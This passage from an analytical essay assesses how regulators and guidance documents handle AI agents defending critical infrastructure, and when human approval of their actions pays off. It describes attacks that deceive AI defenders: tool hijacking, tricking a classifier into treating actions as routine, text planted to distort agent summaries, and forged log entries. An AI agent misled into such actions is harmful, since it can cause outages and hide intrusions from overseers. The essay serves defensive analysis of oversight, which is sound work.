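In one of the agencies' invented examples, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's powers. The logs record a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays discovery. The agencies acknowledge that agents can also act faster than people can monitor them.

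They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems. They also advise having a person approve any high-impact action in advance, such as resetting a system, opening a connection out of the network or deleting critical records.

The agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Friendly Fire, in which a classifier made that decision, shows the risk of delegating it. An attacker who can trick an AI into classifying an action as routine can also trick it into deciding that the action needs no approval.

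Some of the agencies' advice is weaker, such as their suggestion that several agents should agree before one takes an action of moderate importance, with a person joining only when the stakes are high. Friendly Fire misled models from two companies with the same material, so agreement between agents is poor evidence if they have all read the same text. The agencies give better advice when they recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. They also want to prevent agents from writing to those logs.

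Taken literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks would rule out much of what agents already do in SOCs. But in the same month the Australian agency also published *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advice for security teams that describes AI carrying out several response plans at once at machine speed and allows it to act alone if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. The two documents are compatible if isolating an office laptop counts as low-risk because someone can reconnect it.

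The advice for security teams includes an example of a security operations centre (SOC) that gradually becomes confident in its AI's ability to suppress false alarms. The example doesn't mention anyone checking whether the suppressed alerts were false. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued that a track record of this kind cannot justify trust. But elsewhere the Australian Signals Directorate tells buyers to ask suppliers for figures on missed threats and to test how a tool performs during malicious activity. A SOC that followed that advice would have better grounds for its confidence.

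### The American executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It binds federal agencies but not the companies that run infrastructure. It gave CISA 30 days to expand programmes that improve AI-enabled defences and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Where appropriate, these tools could include "covered frontier models", models that the National Security Agency judges to have especially advanced hacking abilities.

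Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The order doesn't address AI defenders that an attacker has deceived, and it sets no conditions that an AI must meet before it acts. CISA could narrow this gap by attaching the advice in the two guidance documents above, which it helped write, to the tools it helps distribute. But the order doesn't require this, and a rural hospital that receives a powerful agent may not have anyone who has read the guidance.

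Deception is also less dangerous in some of the uses the order promotes. The order creates a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to find, confirm and repair software flaws. If an AI reports a flaw that doesn't exist, an engineer can find the error by trying to reproduce the flaw. If the AI misses a real flaw, the software is no less secure than before, provided that nobody treats the lack of a report as proof of safety.

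### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for companies, and the strictest apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and resistant to attack. It also requires that people be able to oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily.

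An AI that guards a power station against intruders is outside this class under Recital 55 of the Act. In the recital's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" do not qualify as safety components. A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation but does not create rules. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude these components, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

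The recital defines safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, such as a system that monitors water pressure. It gives no separate reason for excluding cybersecurity tools. Presumably, lawmakers thought that these tools protect computers and so protect the infrastructure only indirectly.

That reasoning works fairly well for a detector that only raises alerts, because an intruder it misses still has to find a way to damage the plant. It works badly for an agent that can isolate industrial controllers, because a deceived agent could by itself cause an outage like the one at the smaller Polish heat plant.

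The Act's definition gives some support for including such an agent, because it also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety. In July 2026, lawmakers exempted AI used only for purposes such as convenience or automation, unless its failure would be dangerous. How these rules fit with the exclusion for cybersecurity seems unsettled.

The word "solely" also matters because some detectors serve both cybersecurity and safety. A detector that compares pump readings with a physical model can find a broken sensor as well as a forged reading, and the draft guidelines include systems that detect situations likely to lead directly to physical harm. Such a detector could be high-risk, while the agent that triages the same plant's security alerts is not. Suppliers state what their products are for, so they have an incentive to describe them as purely for cybersecurity.

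Excluded products are still subject to some regulation. Another EU law sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, and lawmakers intended the two laws to complement each other. A practical argument for the exclusion is that security companies have to change their detectors quickly when attackers change their methods, and extra compliance work could slow them down.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the class that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

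Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a water company could buy a detector in 2029 that meets none of the requirements if the supplier first sold that model in 2027. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A detector that its supplier retrains every month may lose the exemption if regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

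### How well people oversee AI

Guidance from CISA and the Five Eyes assumes that a person will often notice when an AI is wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate lists overreliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks and tells buyers to ask how a product prevents automation bias. But none of these documents cites an experiment that measures how often security analysts accept wrong advice from an AI.

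Psychologists have studied automation bias mainly in other settings, such as cockpits and hospitals. People who have an automated aid tend to miss problems that it doesn't flag, and they sometimes follow its advice even when other instruments contradict it. This is a good reason to expect the same problem in a security operations centre, but the rate could be higher or lower. Security analysts see many false alarms and know that attackers lie, which may make them more sceptical, but they also handle far more cases than a pilot does.

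After the Hugging Face intrusion, Wijk and colleagues were slow to catch some of their AI analyst's mistakes, even though they suspected it might mislead them. OpenAI's staff made the opposite error when they let the test continue despite an accurate warning. These cases show that skill and suspicion do not guarantee good oversight, but they cannot be used to estimate how often oversight fails.

A SOC could measure its own rate by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue that its analysts approve. It would have to make sure that an approved test proposal had no real effect. If an analyst rejected all 50 of them, the SOC could be fairly confident that the analyst approves fewer than about 6% of such proposals, because someone who approved 6% would get through all 50 without a mistake only

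0.94^50 ≈ 4.5%

of the time. Giving some analysts the original logs and others only the AI's summary would also show how much the logs help. The result would probably be too optimistic for a real attack, since an attacker may prepare a more convincing case than the SOC's own testers do.

### What the reviewer sees

Even an analyst with no automation bias cannot correct an error without evidence of it. In Ghostjacking, nothing in the agent's report showed the analyst that the attacker had written the finding the agent relied on.

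The value of a reassuring summary, like that of the forged log entry in the earlier calculation, depends on how often it would also appear during an attack. If an attacker can make the AI write the same summary during an attack as on an ordinary day, even a skilled and careful analyst can't tell from the summary whether an attack is under way. An analyst who doesn't know about the deception will still feel reassured.

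In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, the most effective planted text distorted nearly every summary. An approval step based on those summaries would have delayed decisions and added little protection. It might even have done harm, because colleagues tend to look less closely at a decision that a person has already approved.

The remedy is to give the human reviewer evidence that did not pass through the AI. Xia's simulation of a power grid with independent meters suggests how much this can help, although the reviewer there was a program.

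The original log is better than a summary for a human reviewer, but the attacker may have written part of it. An analyst may detect a forged approval by knowing that colleagues never record approvals in the field for a browser's name, or by telephoning the colleague who supposedly gave it. But an analyst in a hurry can mistake an attacker's note for a colleague's, just as an AI can, so the log should show which fields an outsider could have written.

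Even with better evidence, human approval of actions does not help when a deceived agent wrongly closes an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval for high-impact "outputs" as well as actions, which could include a decision to close an important alert, but their examples are all actions. If a large SOC required approval for every closed alert, analysts would again have to read tens of thousands a day.

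A narrower rule, like the one in Canale's system, is more realistic. A power company could send every alert about its control systems to an analyst, if there are few enough to read properly.

### When approval is worth the delay

Human approval works best when few actions need it. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take more than 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. One tired analyst would probably approve most of them after a glance. If only five actions a day need approval, the checks take 50 minutes and the analyst can look at the evidence each time.

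It also works best when a wrong action is expensive. Suppose that 90% of an agent's proposals to isolate a machine are right, and that waiting an hour for approval lets a real attack do another $20,000 of damage. Waiting then costs an average of

0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000

per proposal. If the agent acts at once, the average cost of its mistakes is 10% of the cost of a wrong isolation. With the earlier figures, this is $100 for an office laptop and $50,000 for a factory server. The agent should isolate the laptop immediately and ask about the server.

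For the server, approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer is good enough. If the reviewer catches a share h of the wrong proposals and never rejects a correct one, approval saves an average of $50,000 × h and costs $18,000. It pays for itself only when

h > 18,000 / 50,000 = 36%.

A reviewer who sees only a deceived agent's summary may well fall below that figure. The company would then do better to let the agent act immediately or to forbid the action. These costs are invented and apply to ordinary errors. An attacker who can trigger wrong proposals at will can raise their rate well above 10%, which makes a good reviewer more valuable.

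Human approval also requires someone to be available. A rural hospital with no security staff at night would have to wait until morning for approval, by which time an intruder might have reached every computer. For such a hospital, the most practical part of the official advice is to approve certain reversible actions in advance. An administrator could decide that the agent may isolate any office computer but no machine that treats patients. Because this decision is made before any attack begins, an attacker cannot influence it with false evidence about a particular case.

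### How much authority to give

The case for faster adoption is strong where nobody would otherwise respond to an attack. The executive order is aimed partly at small operators in this position. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. Requiring human approval for every action would slow defenders down.

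Even after the intrusion, the Australian agency recommended approval points for higher-risk activities, actions that people can review and reverse, and autonomy that increases only as confidence in the system grows. Companies can limit an agent's authority and keep most of its speed by letting it act alone where mistakes would do little harm. Technical limits, such as a ban on isolating critical machines, work even when nobody is watching, but a company that relies on them still needs another way to find the attacks its agent misses.

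The AI Now Institute would keep agents out of critical infrastructure altogether. Its argument is stronger for the machines that run a plant than for its office systems, because pumps and turbines behave predictably enough for engineers to write fixed checks, and a wrong action can cause physical damage. CISA and its partners partly agree. They advise operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI, and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand.

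Operators can keep agents out of the control room and still use AI and automation. A language model can write fixed physical checks, as one did for the simulated water network. Operators can also keep simpler automatic responses, one of which prevented the worst damage at the large Polish heat plant.
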